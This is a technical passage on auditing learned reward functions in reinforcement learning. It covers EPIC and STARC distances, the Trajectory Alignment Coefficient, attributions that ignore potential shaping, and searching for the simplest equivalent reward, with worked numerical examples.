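The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always increases the estimate, because the estimate is a sum of absolute values. They do not consider this a serious problem for ranking rewards. It is more serious for someone with a single learned reward, because an exact distance of 0.9 would mean a correlation of only 0.6. Measuring the distance between that reward and a shaped copy of it would at least show how much of the result is noise.

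Researchers can use distances to track how a reward function changes during design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises it. Repeated revisions brought diminishing returns, probably because they mainly adjusted the weights on existing terms instead of changing the reward's structure. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this. However, a small distance shows only that a reward is close to the reference reward, which may itself be flawed. In two of the benchmark's humanoid tasks, nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural.

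Researchers have also started to use EPIC distance as a training objective for reward models, as in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025). This objective can't determine the potential on its own, so a raw saliency map of the model could contain any amount of shaping.

All these distances need a second reward function for comparison. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends them mainly for datasets that contain the true rewards. When the true rewards are unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping models trained with different methods or data, since a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Given the regret bound, interpreting one model would then provide some assurance about the others. But models trained on the same biased data could agree and still be wrong.

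### Comparing rankings with people's preferences

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) replaces the true reward with a person's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to compare pairs of trajectories, rank the same pairs by their returns under the reward, and measure the agreement with a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

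TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means the opposite order.

In their driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The person also considers a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, which has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the gamble, the TAC would be 1 and would not reveal the fault.

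Positive rescaling never changes the TAC. In tasks that never end, potential shaping is guaranteed not to change it if and only if both options in each pair have the same distribution of initial states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the order of the two options' returns. For example, the delivery robot's return for delivering a parcel is 11 from the depot and 10 from the lobby. A potential of 5 at the depot and 0 elsewhere lowers the first return to 6 and leaves the second at 10.

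Muslimani and colleagues tested the TAC with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for a small gridworld with food and water. Participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the TAC. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale when they had the TAC. The "expert" preferences came from the task's performance measure, so they were probably more consistent than a real person's would be.

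The scores also depend on the number of trajectories. Across 54 reward functions, scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. With 25 trajectories, the correlation rose to 0.93. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories with clearly different behaviour, because a narrow selection can miss a fault, as can a narrow coverage distribution.

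In a follow-up with real human judgements and a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in a simulator. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the TAC and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Tuning the weights was also slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments even with the TAC.

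They therefore trained reward models to maximise the score directly. The TAC changes only when a pair changes order, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Their Soft-TAC instead averages

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

over the pairs, where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes it closer to a simple count of agreements. Unlike the TAC, Soft-TAC depends on the reward's scale, because doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling α. In three simulated control tasks, reward models trained with Soft-TAC did at least as well as models trained with the usual preference loss.

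## Building an attribution that ignores equivalent changes

A distance compares two rewards, and the second can come from a copy of the reward model with one input hidden. If hiding the carpet's brightness leaves an equivalent reward, the brightness cannot affect how policies rank. Masking an input this way is one of four ways to build the attribution. The others start from the canonical form, the gap between two actions, or the return.

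### The requirement

Suppose that a state is a list of features. Let μ be a mask, a rule that replaces feature i with a fixed value and leaves the other features alone. The reward with feature i removed is

R₋ᵢ(s, a, s') = R(μ(s), a, μ(s'))

An attribution that gives each feature a score should meet two conditions:

1. R and λR + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) have the same scores, for every λ > 0 and every potential Φ.
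2. Feature i has a score of zero only if R₋ᵢ is equivalent to R.

Muslimani and colleagues require the first condition of any measure of reward quality, because without it equivalent rewards can receive different assessments. This condition alone is too weak, since an attribution could meet it by giving every feature a score of zero. The second condition prevents an attribution from hiding a feature that changes the ranking of policies. "Equivalent" can have the standard meaning, or it can include S'-redistribution if the environment is known and fixed.

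An attribution that meets both conditions can still fail to distinguish a reward R from its negative, −R. The two rank policies in opposite orders, but masking a feature moves each of them by the same distance. An attribution therefore needs signed scores, or a separate check on the direction of each feature's effect.

### What has a published test

No published method appears to meet both conditions for the output of a reward model. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) computes gradient saliency and EPIC distances for the same learned rewards, but separately, so shaping can still alter the saliency.

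Some methods do the reverse and turn attributions into shaping. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) estimates the value function with a simple model of the state's features, reads each feature's importance from that model, and uses the estimate as a potential to speed up training. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the running total of attribution scores along a sequence as the potential. In both cases, the scores help define the shaping, which is the part of a reward that an invariant attribution has to leave out.

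Work on explaining agents comes closer, since some of its methods already ignore shaping. Their designers had other aims, though, and the methods explain an agent's choices or returns instead of a reward model. The table separates published results from what only follows from them.

| Procedure | Published | Untested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiate or occlude the canonical reward | Canonical forms, gradients, occlusion | The combination | For EPIC, 2N extra reward evaluations per transition |
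| Mask a feature and measure the distance | EPIC and STARC distances | Using a masked copy as the second reward | One more canonicalisation per feature |
| Compare two actions | Reward difference explanations, action-specific saliency | Using them to audit a reward model | A Q-function |
| Attribute the return | Shapley values for an agent's expected return | Gradients of a trajectory's return, regret after masking | A policy, or recorded trajectories for the gradients |

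### An example with three features

Let each state have three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equal to 0 or 1, let γ = 0.9, and let the reward be

R = x₁(s') + 0.5x₃(s') + 0.9 × 5x₂(s') − 5x₂(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = 5x₂. An agent that enters a state with x₂ = 1 gains 4.5 and then loses 5 one step later, which is 4.5 after discounting, so the two cancel. Only x₁ and x₃ matter, and x₁ matters twice as much as x₃.

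The gradient ranks the features differently. For the next state, it is 1 for x₁, 4.5 for x₂ and 0.5 for x₃. For the current state, it is −5 for x₂. A saliency map would rank x₂, the irrelevant feature, well above the others.

To compute the distances, we treat all eight states as equally likely, so each feature independently takes either value with probability 1/2, and we draw s and s' independently. Where the dynamics matter, we assume that the agent can move from any state to any state and that the task never ends.

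### Differentiating the canonical reward

The most direct procedure is to canonicalise the reward, divide it by its standard deviation over the coverage distribution, and apply an ordinary attribution method to the result. The first two steps turn equivalent rewards into the same function, so any attribution method meets the first condition.

With EPIC, the gradient over the next state becomes

∂C/∂s' = ∂R/∂s' + γ∇m(s')

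where m(s) is the average reward for jumping from s to a random state. The first term measures how a feature affects the reward for entering s', and the second how it affects the reward for leaving, discounted by one step. In the example, m(s) = 3 − 5x₂(s), so the gradient for x₂ is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Over the current state it is −5 + 5 = 0. The gradients for x₁ and x₃ are still 1 and 0.5, or 1.79 and 0.89 after dividing by the standard deviation of 0.56.

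EPIC also meets the second condition if the features can vary independently and we look at every transition. If the canonical reward does not depend on feature i, masking that feature leaves the canonical reward unchanged, so R₋ᵢ is equivalent to R. The converse also holds, because R₋ᵢ does not depend on feature i, so its canonical form doesn't either.

This procedure takes little enough compute to use on single transitions. It has the same weaknesses as the canonical form. The split between current and next state depends on the rule, and EPIC includes the network's gradients at impossible transitions.

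### Masking a feature and measuring the distance

The second procedure canonicalises R and R₋ᵢ separately and measures the EPIC or STARC distance between them. The calculation is short here because x₂ drops out and the remaining reward depends only on the next state. For such rewards, the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the raw values. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to evaluate rewards for reaching a goal.

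A fair coin has a variance of 0.25, so the canonical reward x₁ + 0.5x₃ has a variance of 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. Masking x₁ leaves 0.5x₃, whose correlation with the original is √(0.0625/0.3125) = 0.45, so the distance is √((1 − 0.45)/2) = 0.53. Masking x₃ leaves x₁, with a correlation of √(0.25/0.3125) = 0.89 and a distance of 0.23. Masking x₂ in both states removes only shaping, so the distance is 0.

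STARC gives the same three numbers in this environment if we use the advantage of a random policy and the halved L2 distance. But if x₁ is the weather, which changes at random whatever the agent does, the STARC distance for x₁ falls to 0 because no policy can affect x₁, while the EPIC distance is still 0.53. The choice between STARC and EPIC again depends on whether the environment will stay the same.

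Each feature needs another full canonicalisation, so masking the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 Atari frame one at a time would take a lot of computation. Masking regions or objects is more practical.

Duplicate features cause a different problem. Suppose a fourth feature always equals x₁, and the reward is x₁(s') + x₄(s'). Masking either one halves the effect of their shared value on the reward. This is a positive rescaling, so both features have a distance of 0 even though the reward depends on nothing else. Masking groups of features together would reveal their importance, as would Shapley values, which would divide the credit equally between them.

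### Why both states need the same mask

A feature has to be masked in both states of a transition. In the example, fixing x₂ at 0 only in s' removes the 4.5 for entering but leaves the 5 for leaving. The canonical form of the result is x₁(s') + 0.5x₃(s') − 4.5x₂(s'), up to a constant. Its variance is 5.375 and its correlation with the original is √(0.3125/5.375) = 0.24. The distance is therefore 0.62, which gives the irrelevant feature x₂ a higher score than x₁.

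The general rule is that masking preserves equivalence if the same mask applies to both states, and fails for some potentials if it doesn't. To prove it, let μ be the mask for s and ν the mask for s'. Masking a shaped reward R' gives

R'(μ(s), a, ν(s')) = R(μ(s), a, ν(s')) + γΦ(ν(s')) − Φ(μ(s))

If ν and μ are the same, the last two terms are potential shaping with potential Φ(μ(s)). The masked copies of R and R' are then equivalent, and they are equally far from their respective originals.

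Now suppose that the masks differ and that any state can follow any other. The leftover terms are shaping only if there is some potential Ψ with

γΦ(ν(s')) − Φ(μ(s)) = γΨ(s') − Ψ(s)

for all s and s'. We can rearrange this as

γ[Φ(ν(s')) − Ψ(s')] = Φ(μ(s)) − Ψ(s)

The left side depends only on s' and the right side only on s, so both equal some constant k. Solving each side for Ψ and comparing the results gives Φ(μ(s)) − Φ(ν(s)) = k − k/γ, which is the same in every state.

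Suppose the masks give different results in some state, p under μ and q under ν, and let Φ be 1 at p and 0 everywhere else. The difference is 1 in this state, so it must be 1 in every state, which is possible only if μ turns every state into p. Likewise, letting Φ be 1 only at q shows that ν turns every state into q. So the only exception is a pair of masks that each hide every feature and leave a constant. If any feature stays visible, unequal masks fail to remove at least one potential.

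Applying "the same mask" to s and s' means applying the same rule to both, though it may cover different pixels in each. For example, the rule can be to erase the ball wherever it appears. If the mask instead erases from both states the region the ball occupies in s', and that region is chosen afresh for each transition, it does not apply a single rule, because what it erases from s depends on s'. A mask should also leave terminal states unchanged, since their potential has to stay at zero.

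Many methods fill a hidden feature with typical values instead of a fixed one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) compares two ways to do this. Drawing the values without regard to the visible features can produce states that don't exist. Drawing them to fit the visible features avoids this, but it can credit a feature that the function never uses if that feature is correlated with one the function does use. Either choice preserves equivalence if we average over the draws and fill in each state from its own visible features. A model that guesses the hidden part of s from both s and s' would break this condition, and the averaged potential would then depend on both states.

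The condition applies only to masking before canonicalisation. Canonicalisation removes the shaping, so masking one state afterwards is safe.

### When masking leaves nothing

Suppose we mask x₁ and x₃ together. The remaining reward, 4.5x₂(s') − 5x₂(s), is pure shaping, so its canonical form is zero everywhere. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so the EPIC distance is undefined too. The same thing happens whenever a reward depends on a single feature and we mask it, so the most important feature gets no score.

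STARC, from Skalse and colleagues, avoids this by leaving a zero canonical form at zero. The original reward function has length 1 after normalisation, so its distance to zero is 1, or 0.5 if distances are halved. If the original is pure shaping, every distance is 0, which is correct because all policies are equally good.

Oddly, under the convention, removing x₁ alone gives a larger distance (0.53) than removing both x₁ and x₃ (0.5), because the normalisation scales the remaining reward, 0.5x₃, back up to full length. Any masked reward whose correlation with the original is below 0.5 is further from the original than no reward at all.

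An alternative is to divide both canonical forms by the size of the original:

‖C(R) − C(R₋ᵢ)‖ / ‖C(R)‖

Shaping cancels in both parts of this fraction, and a rescaling multiplies both by λ, so the first condition still holds.

| Masked | EPIC distance | Change relative to the original's size |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| x₃ | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| x₂ in both states | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ in the next state only | 0.62 | 4.02 |
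| x₁ and x₃ | Undefined (0.5 under STARC's convention) | 1 |

The relative change needs a convention only when the original reward is pure shaping, and it would give 0.5 to each of the two duplicate features. However, it also credits a feature whose removal only shrinks the reward, even though shrinking does not change the ranking of policies. This is a fault if the agent is optimal, but it is useful for an entropy-regularised agent because the reward's scale affects that agent's behaviour.

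Estimated canonical forms are rarely exactly zero, even when the true ones are. Dividing by a tiny size would scale the noise up to unit length, and since noise has almost no correlation with the original, the distance would come out near 0.71. It is safer to check the size before dividing. Running a reward made only of shaping through the same estimator shows which sizes to treat as zero.

### Comparing two actions

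Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the gap between two actions,

Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

does not change. The advantage is a special case. Attributing either one removes shaping without a canonical form, and S'-redistribution as well.

In the example, let action 1 lead to a state where only x₁ is 1, and action 2 to a state where x₂ and x₃ are 1. Leaving out the shared term −5x₂(s), the immediate reward is 1 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, a difference of 4. But action 2 also leads to a penalty of 5 on the next step, which is 4.5 after discounting. Action 1's Q-value is therefore higher by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, with x₁ contributing +1, x₃ contributing −0.5 and x₂ nothing.

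Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, publish a method of this kind for rewards that are sums of meaningful types, such as fuel costs and crash penalties. Their agent learns a separate Q-function for each type c. A reward difference explanation lists the gaps

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

which add up to the total gap. Long lists are hard to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose that one route beats another by 7 on time, 4 on safety and 1 on noise, but loses by 8 on battery use and 1 on wear. The disadvantages add up to 9. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is time and safety, with a total of 11. Without safety, the smaller of the two, only 7 would remain, and battery use alone outweighs that. The explanation is therefore that time and safety together outweigh battery use.

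The separate Q-functions must all describe the same policy. An earlier algorithm, HRA, trains each Q-function as if its reward type were the only one. In a gridworld with cliffs and treasure, the HRA agent stayed beside the treasure, walking into a wall until the episode ended. The decomposition showed that this happened because, for every move except taking the treasure, HRA predicted extra gold that its policy would never collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the best action for the total reward, then update every Q-function towards the value of that action. They prove that this converges to the correct values when the states and actions fit in a table.

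Their most relevant result comes from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing whose standard reward includes shaping terms. The explanations showed that these terms, mainly those for velocity and distance to the landing pad, governed almost all of the agent's decisions, while the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered. Juozapaitis and colleagues say practitioners need to know this. In theory, if a reward type is pure potential shaping, its Q-value is −Φ(s) for every action, so its gap is exactly zero. Large gaps therefore mean either that the shaping in Lunar Lander is not neutral at the discount factor they used, or that the learned Q-values were wrong. Checking whether the gap is zero is a useful test of both the shaping and the Q-values.

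Reward decomposition has since become a common way to explain agents, often combined with other methods, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It is harder to apply to a learned reward model, which outputs one number with no labelled parts. Someone has to choose the parts, and moving a term from one part to another changes the explanation even though the total reward stays the same.

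Saliency methods for agents work on the state's features instead. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues can map either the policy or the value estimate V(s). For an agent trained on a shaped reward, the value map includes the change in Φ, but the policy map does not. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem in chess. Removing the white queen lowers the value of every move, so older methods highlight the queen even when it has nothing to do with the move the program chose.

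Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, converts the Q-values into probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). It then scores a feature by how much removing it lowers the probability of the chosen move, and reduces the score if the removal also changes the relative probabilities of the other moves. Like a soft-optimal policy, these probabilities change under rescaling but not under shaping, so SARFA ignores shaping, although this was not a design goal. Dividing the Q-values by their typical spread before converting them would also remove the effect of rescaling.

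Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with the maps of two earlier methods. A map that highlights the wrong pieces can therefore be worse than no map. This supports explaining the choice instead of the value, but the experiment involved no shaped rewards.

The distinction also matters on Atari. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a Q-value combines the value of the state with the value of the action. Their Pac-Man agent had Q-values of around 1 in some states and 50 in others. They tested five saliency methods against both Q-values and the advantage. The methods performed considerably differently on the two tests, so a saliency map that explains the Q-value well may not explain why the agent chose an action.

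Action contrasts can miss information that a reward audit needs. In the three-feature example, the best destination and the gap between two destinations are the same from every state. A saliency map of the gap over the current state would therefore be blank, although the reward depends strongly on x₁. The map shows which observations affect the decision, but an auditor may want to know which features the reward depends on. Comparing whole responses from a language model avoids this problem because the response is both the action and the input.

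### Attributing the return

Differences between returns from the same starting state are also safe to explain, since shaping shifts all of those returns equally.

Beechey and colleagues' SVERL framework applies Shapley values to the expected return. To measure what a set of features contributes in state s, they let the agent see only those features in s and all features in other states. In s, the agent averages its usual action probabilities over all the states that look the same given the visible features. The Shapley values divide among the features the return that the agent would lose if it saw none of them in s.

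In the road-sign example, a car earns −1 for each turn and 10 for reaching its destination, without discounting. Each sign has two features, a direction and a distance. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the return is 8 whichever features the car sees, and both features score 0. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip. The return is 9 if the car sees either feature and 4 if it sees neither, so each feature scores 2.5.

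All of these returns start from the same state, so shaping does not change the scores. Dividing the scores by their total size removes the scale. This property follows directly from the definition, although the framework was not designed to have it.

Applying Shapley values to the value function itself does not work, because shaping changes the scores. These scores describe how features help an observer predict the return, which Beechey and colleagues treat as a separate question. The car's value is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, and an observer who sees no features would guess 8.5. Each feature therefore scores −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second. Shaping with a potential of −1 at the first junction and 0 elsewhere makes both values 9 and all the prediction scores 0, while the scores for the actual return stay the same. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with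 Shapley Values* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the framework, had already raised a different objection, that explanations of the value function don't relate to an agent's performance or behaviour.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires a separate expected return for every set of features. A 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, was near the limit of what could be calculated exactly. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the returns for every combination of state and visible features, and another to predict the Shapley values. Approximation errors will not cancel the way shaping does in the exact calculation, so equivalent rewards may get slightly different scores.

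SVERL also explains what the agent needs to see, which may differ from what the reward model responds to. To attribute the return to the reward model's inputs, we could train one agent on R and another on R₋ᵢ, and compare their returns under R. In the three-feature example, always choosing x₁ = x₃ = 1 earns 1.5 per step, or 15 in total, apart from the shaping of the initial state. An agent trained on R₋₁ would still choose x₃ = 1 but might always leave x₁ at 0, for a return of 5. The worst possible return is 0, so masking x₁ can lose 10/15, or 67%, of the range. Masking x₃ loses at most 33%, and masking x₂ loses nothing. Comparing returns is the most direct measure of whether a feature matters, but it takes a training run for each feature, and a failed run would make its feature look important. A STARC distance gives an upper bound on the same loss without any training.

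Differentiating the return of a recorded trajectory takes much less computation and needs no sampling or value function. Each state in the middle of a trajectory appears twice, first as the next state of one transition and then as the current state of the following one. Shaping adds γᵗ∇Φ(s_t) to the gradient through the first appearance and subtracts the same amount through the second, so the two terms cancel exactly for any potential. In the example, the gradient for x₂ is proportional to 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, and the gradients for x₁ and x₃ are proportional to 1 and 0.5.

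This is the gradient version of Jenner and colleagues' curl, because it changes a state in the middle of a path while both ends stay fixed. Only the maps for the first state, and for the last one if the recording stops early, can still contain shaping, so they should be left out. The discount factor also has to be correct. The weakness is that the gradient holds the rest of the trajectory fixed, whereas in reality a different state might lead to different later states.

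*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) replaces part of the behaviour instead of one feature. It shows the original trajectory beside an alternative and compares their rewards. A model trained on these comparisons as a stand-in for a human reader became better, though not perfect, at predicting the learned reward on new trajectories. Both trajectories should start in the same state and run to the end of the episode so that shaping does not affect the comparison.

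### Scores for one transition and for all of them

Gradients and action contrasts describe one transition or one decision, while the masking distance is a single number for the whole coverage distribution. To get a score for each transition from the masking distance, let z be the canonical reward divided by its standard deviation, and zᵢ the same quantity after masking feature i. The squared EPIC distance is the average of (z − zᵢ)²/4 over transitions, so that score is |z − zᵢ|/2, and its root mean square is the masking distance.

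For x₁ in the example, the local score is 0.17 when x₁ and x₃ are equal in the next state and 0.72 when they differ. Their root mean square is 0.53, as before. x₁ matters most where x₃ alone would be misleading about the state. The gradient does not show this because it is 1 at every transition.

It is better to compute a global score by averaging the absolute values of the local gradients, because a feature that helps in half the states and hurts in the other half could otherwise average to zero. Each gradient should also be multiplied by how much the feature varies, because a feature that hardly varies has little effect on the reward even if its gradient is large. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification* plots each feature's variation along a trajectory next to its saliency for this reason. Shapley values are simpler to combine, because the average of the local scores is the Shapley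 value of the average outcome.

User studies suggest that people benefit from both levels. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that explanations of single decisions were generally more useful for identifying an agent's priorities than summaries of its overall behaviour. The summaries also helped when the agents' preferences differed only slightly.

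The main safety risk of a global score is that it can hide a rare feature. Suppose the reward is x₁(s') − 10x₄(s'), where x₄ marks an accident that occurs in one transition in 10,000. Masking x₄ gives an EPIC distance of only 0.10, less than half the score of x₃ in the main example. But an agent that ignored the penalty might cause accidents far more often than they occur in the data. The largest local scores would reveal the feature, as long as the coverage distribution contains at least one accident.

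## Finding the simplest equivalent reward to inspect

A canonical form gives everyone the same member of an equivalence class, but that member may be hard to read. Jenner and Gleave instead search the class for the member that is easiest for a person to understand, then visualise it. They call the search reward preprocessing, and other interpretability tools, such as saliency maps, can also follow it.

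### The search

The method needs an equivalence relation and a cost, which should be lower for rewards that are easier to read. Jenner and Gleave use potential shaping as the equivalence. They represent the potential by a neural network Φ_θ with weights θ, which gives the reward

R_θ(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ_θ(s') − Φ_θ(s)

and use gradient descent to find the weights with the lowest cost.

Their sparsity cost is the average of f(R_θ) over a set of transitions, where f(x) is either |x| (the L1 version) or log(1 + |x|). If most rewards are zero, a reader can concentrate on the few that are not. Counting the nonzero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but a count has no useful gradient, and noise leaves few values of a learned reward at exactly zero.

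The L1 and logarithmic versions differ in how they treat large rewards. Suppose one reward function gives 10 and 0 on two transitions, and another gives 5 and 5. The L1 version adds up to 10 for both. The logarithmic version adds up to 2.4 for the first and 3.6 for the second, so minimising it favours putting all the reward on one transition.

The smoothness cost applies the same two functions to the change in reward from one step to the next:

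f(R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁) − R_θ(s_t₊₁, a_t₊₁, s_t₊₂))

A smooth reward may be nonzero everywhere, but a reader can follow its trend over time.

Gradient descent requires a differentiable cost, but the reward model itself need not be differentiable. For one transition, the derivative of the sparsity cost with respect to the weights is

f'(R_θ) × [γ ∂Φ_θ(s')/∂θ − ∂Φ_θ(s)/∂θ]

The original reward R enters only through its value, so the method works on any model that outputs a number for each transition.

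Jenner and Gleave don't rescale the reward because their plots can handle rewards of any size. Allowing rescaling would also break the search, since multiplying the reward by a number close to zero lowers both quantities it minimizes without making the reward any easier to read.

Unlike a canonical form, the result may differ between equivalent rewards. Two people who start with different members of the class will agree only if there is a single optimum and both searches find it. Rescaling the reward can also change which member has the lowest penalty, because the logarithmic penalties do not grow in proportion to the reward.

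### What counts as simple

No formula captures everything that makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest using several cost functions, each based on one way a reward can be easy to understand, and letting the user choose among the results.

The three-state example shows why one cost may not be enough. The original reward is f(s'), where f is now 1, 0 and −1 for states A, B and C, and γ is 0.5. The table compares four equivalent rewards over the nine possible transitions. The last column is the sum of the sizes of the gradients over the current and next state.

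| Equivalent reward | Transitions with zero reward | Sum of absolute rewards | Sum of absolute gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(s') | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 2f(s) | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.8f(s') + 0.4f(s) | 1 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| ⅔f(s') + ⅔f(s) | 3 | 5.33 | 1.33 |

The third reward has the smallest sum of squares, and the fourth has the lowest L1 sparsity penalty of any member of the class. But the fourth has no more zeros than f(s'), and it is harder to explain because it rewards the agent both for entering a good state and for leaving it.

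### Results on shaped and learned rewards

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on 10 × 10 gridworlds, with a separate potential for each square. In the Goal environment, the reward is 1 on a single square and 0 elsewhere, and in Path it favours a diagonal route to the goal. They shaped each reward in three ways, using the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), the negative of that distance, and random potentials.

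The shaped rewards were hard to interpret, but preprocessing made them close to the originals again. This worked even for Path, whose original reward is not sparse. The L1 sparsity cost and the logarithmic smoothness cost worked only very slightly better than the alternatives.

Learned rewards were much harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained models for both gridworlds on synthetic data, either preferences based on the true reward or expert demonstrations. After preprocessing, the models trained on preferences still looked very noisy, although the goal tended to be somewhat more visible. The models trained on demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) were even further from the true reward.

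Jenner and Gleave infer that these models had not just learned a shaped version of the true reward. If they had, the true reward would be in the equivalence class, and the search could have found a reward at least as simple as the true one. The evidence for this is fairly strong in the gridworlds, because the L1 costs are convex when each square has its own potential, so gradient descent should not get stuck in a poor local minimum. A larger equivalence class might remove more of the noise, but the simplified reward might then have different optimal policies from the original in some environments.

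The last test used mountain car, a control task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The task has infinitely many transitions, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time along expert trajectories. They trained one model on preferences based on the true reward, and another on preferences based on the true reward shaped with the optimal value function, to imitate people who reward progress.

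Preprocessing made both models significantly simpler, especially the second, and the sparsity cost did better than the smoothness cost, but some noise remained. To check whether the search had caused the noise, Jenner and Gleave preprocessed shaped copies of the true reward, and recovered simple rewards without noise. They conclude that the noise probably reflects real errors in the learned models. This check is less conclusive than the gridworld argument, because a learned model could contain a more complicated potential than the ones they tried.

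All of these tasks are small, and Jenner and Gleave judged readability by looking at the plots instead of testing whether people understood the rewards better. No test on a larger reward model appears to have been published since. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites their work but still lists the interpretability of reward models as an open challenge.

### Making the gradients sparse

For saliency maps, Jenner and Gleave suggest making the gradients sparse instead of the rewards. They did not test this, but the cost could be the average of

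Σᵢ |∂R/∂s'ᵢ + γ ∂Φ_θ/∂s'ᵢ| + Σᵢ |∂R/∂sᵢ − ∂Φ_θ/∂sᵢ|

where i runs over the features of a state. The expressions inside the absolute values are the saliency maps of R_θ over the next and current states. The search would therefore remove as much from the maps as shaping allows, and the user would look at what remains. The reward model now has to be differentiable with respect to its inputs, but we can compute its gradients once and store them.

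In the three-state example, minimizing this cost gives f(s'), the reward most people would probably choose. In the delivery-robot example, the gradients of the shaped rewards with respect to c, the brightness of the lobby carpet, were 3.6 for reaching the lobby and −4 for the delivery. Adding −4c to the lobby's potential makes both gradients zero, so the carpet no longer appears in the maps.

Moving a feature's gradient from the next state to the current state multiplies it by 1/γ, which raises the penalty by only about 1% when γ is 0.99. A little noise could change which state the feature is attributed to, so the maps are a better guide to which features matter than to which of the two states they matter in.

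A flexible potential could also overfit. If each state appears in only one sampled transition, the potential can make every map blank, whatever the reward. Drawing the maps for transitions held out from the search would reveal this.

### Whether the simplest reward flatters the model

The simplified reward is exactly equivalent to the original, as long as the potential is bounded and is zero at terminal states. This is the main answer to the concern that searching for simple rewards might make a bad model look good. Even if the search fails and the reward stays hard to read, it keeps the same optimal policies. A decision tree fitted to the reward might have different optimal policies.

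Wehner and colleagues warn that making a reward function more interpretable, whether by using a decision tree or by simplifying it to an equivalent reward, can hurt performance. But an agent can still train on the original reward while people inspect the simplified one.

Exact equivalence does not fully answer the objection, because it applies to the whole reward function, and a person usually sees only part of it. Suppose we inspect the delivery robot's reward only along trajectories where it delivers the parcel. If the search chooses the optimal value function as the potential, both rewards on this route become zero, so the sparsity cost is zero and the plot is a flat line.

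The same trick works for any reward along a single trajectory that ends, even one that rewards the robot for throwing the parcel into a canal. You can see what the reward favours only if the sample includes alternatives, such as parking, which now earns −5. Jenner and Gleave fitted and plotted their mountain-car rewards on expert trajectories, so their plots could have this problem, although their potentials may not have been flexible enough to cause it. Sampling from several policies is safer.

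Simplification is also riskier when the simplified reward only has to match the data approximately. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time, and search for the one with the fewest changes that still explains an agent's policy. The true rewards in their 5 × 5 gridworld changed five times. Given the exact policy, their algorithm found all five changes. When it had to estimate the policy from demonstrations, it looked for the simplest reward within the margin of error:

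| Demonstrations | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

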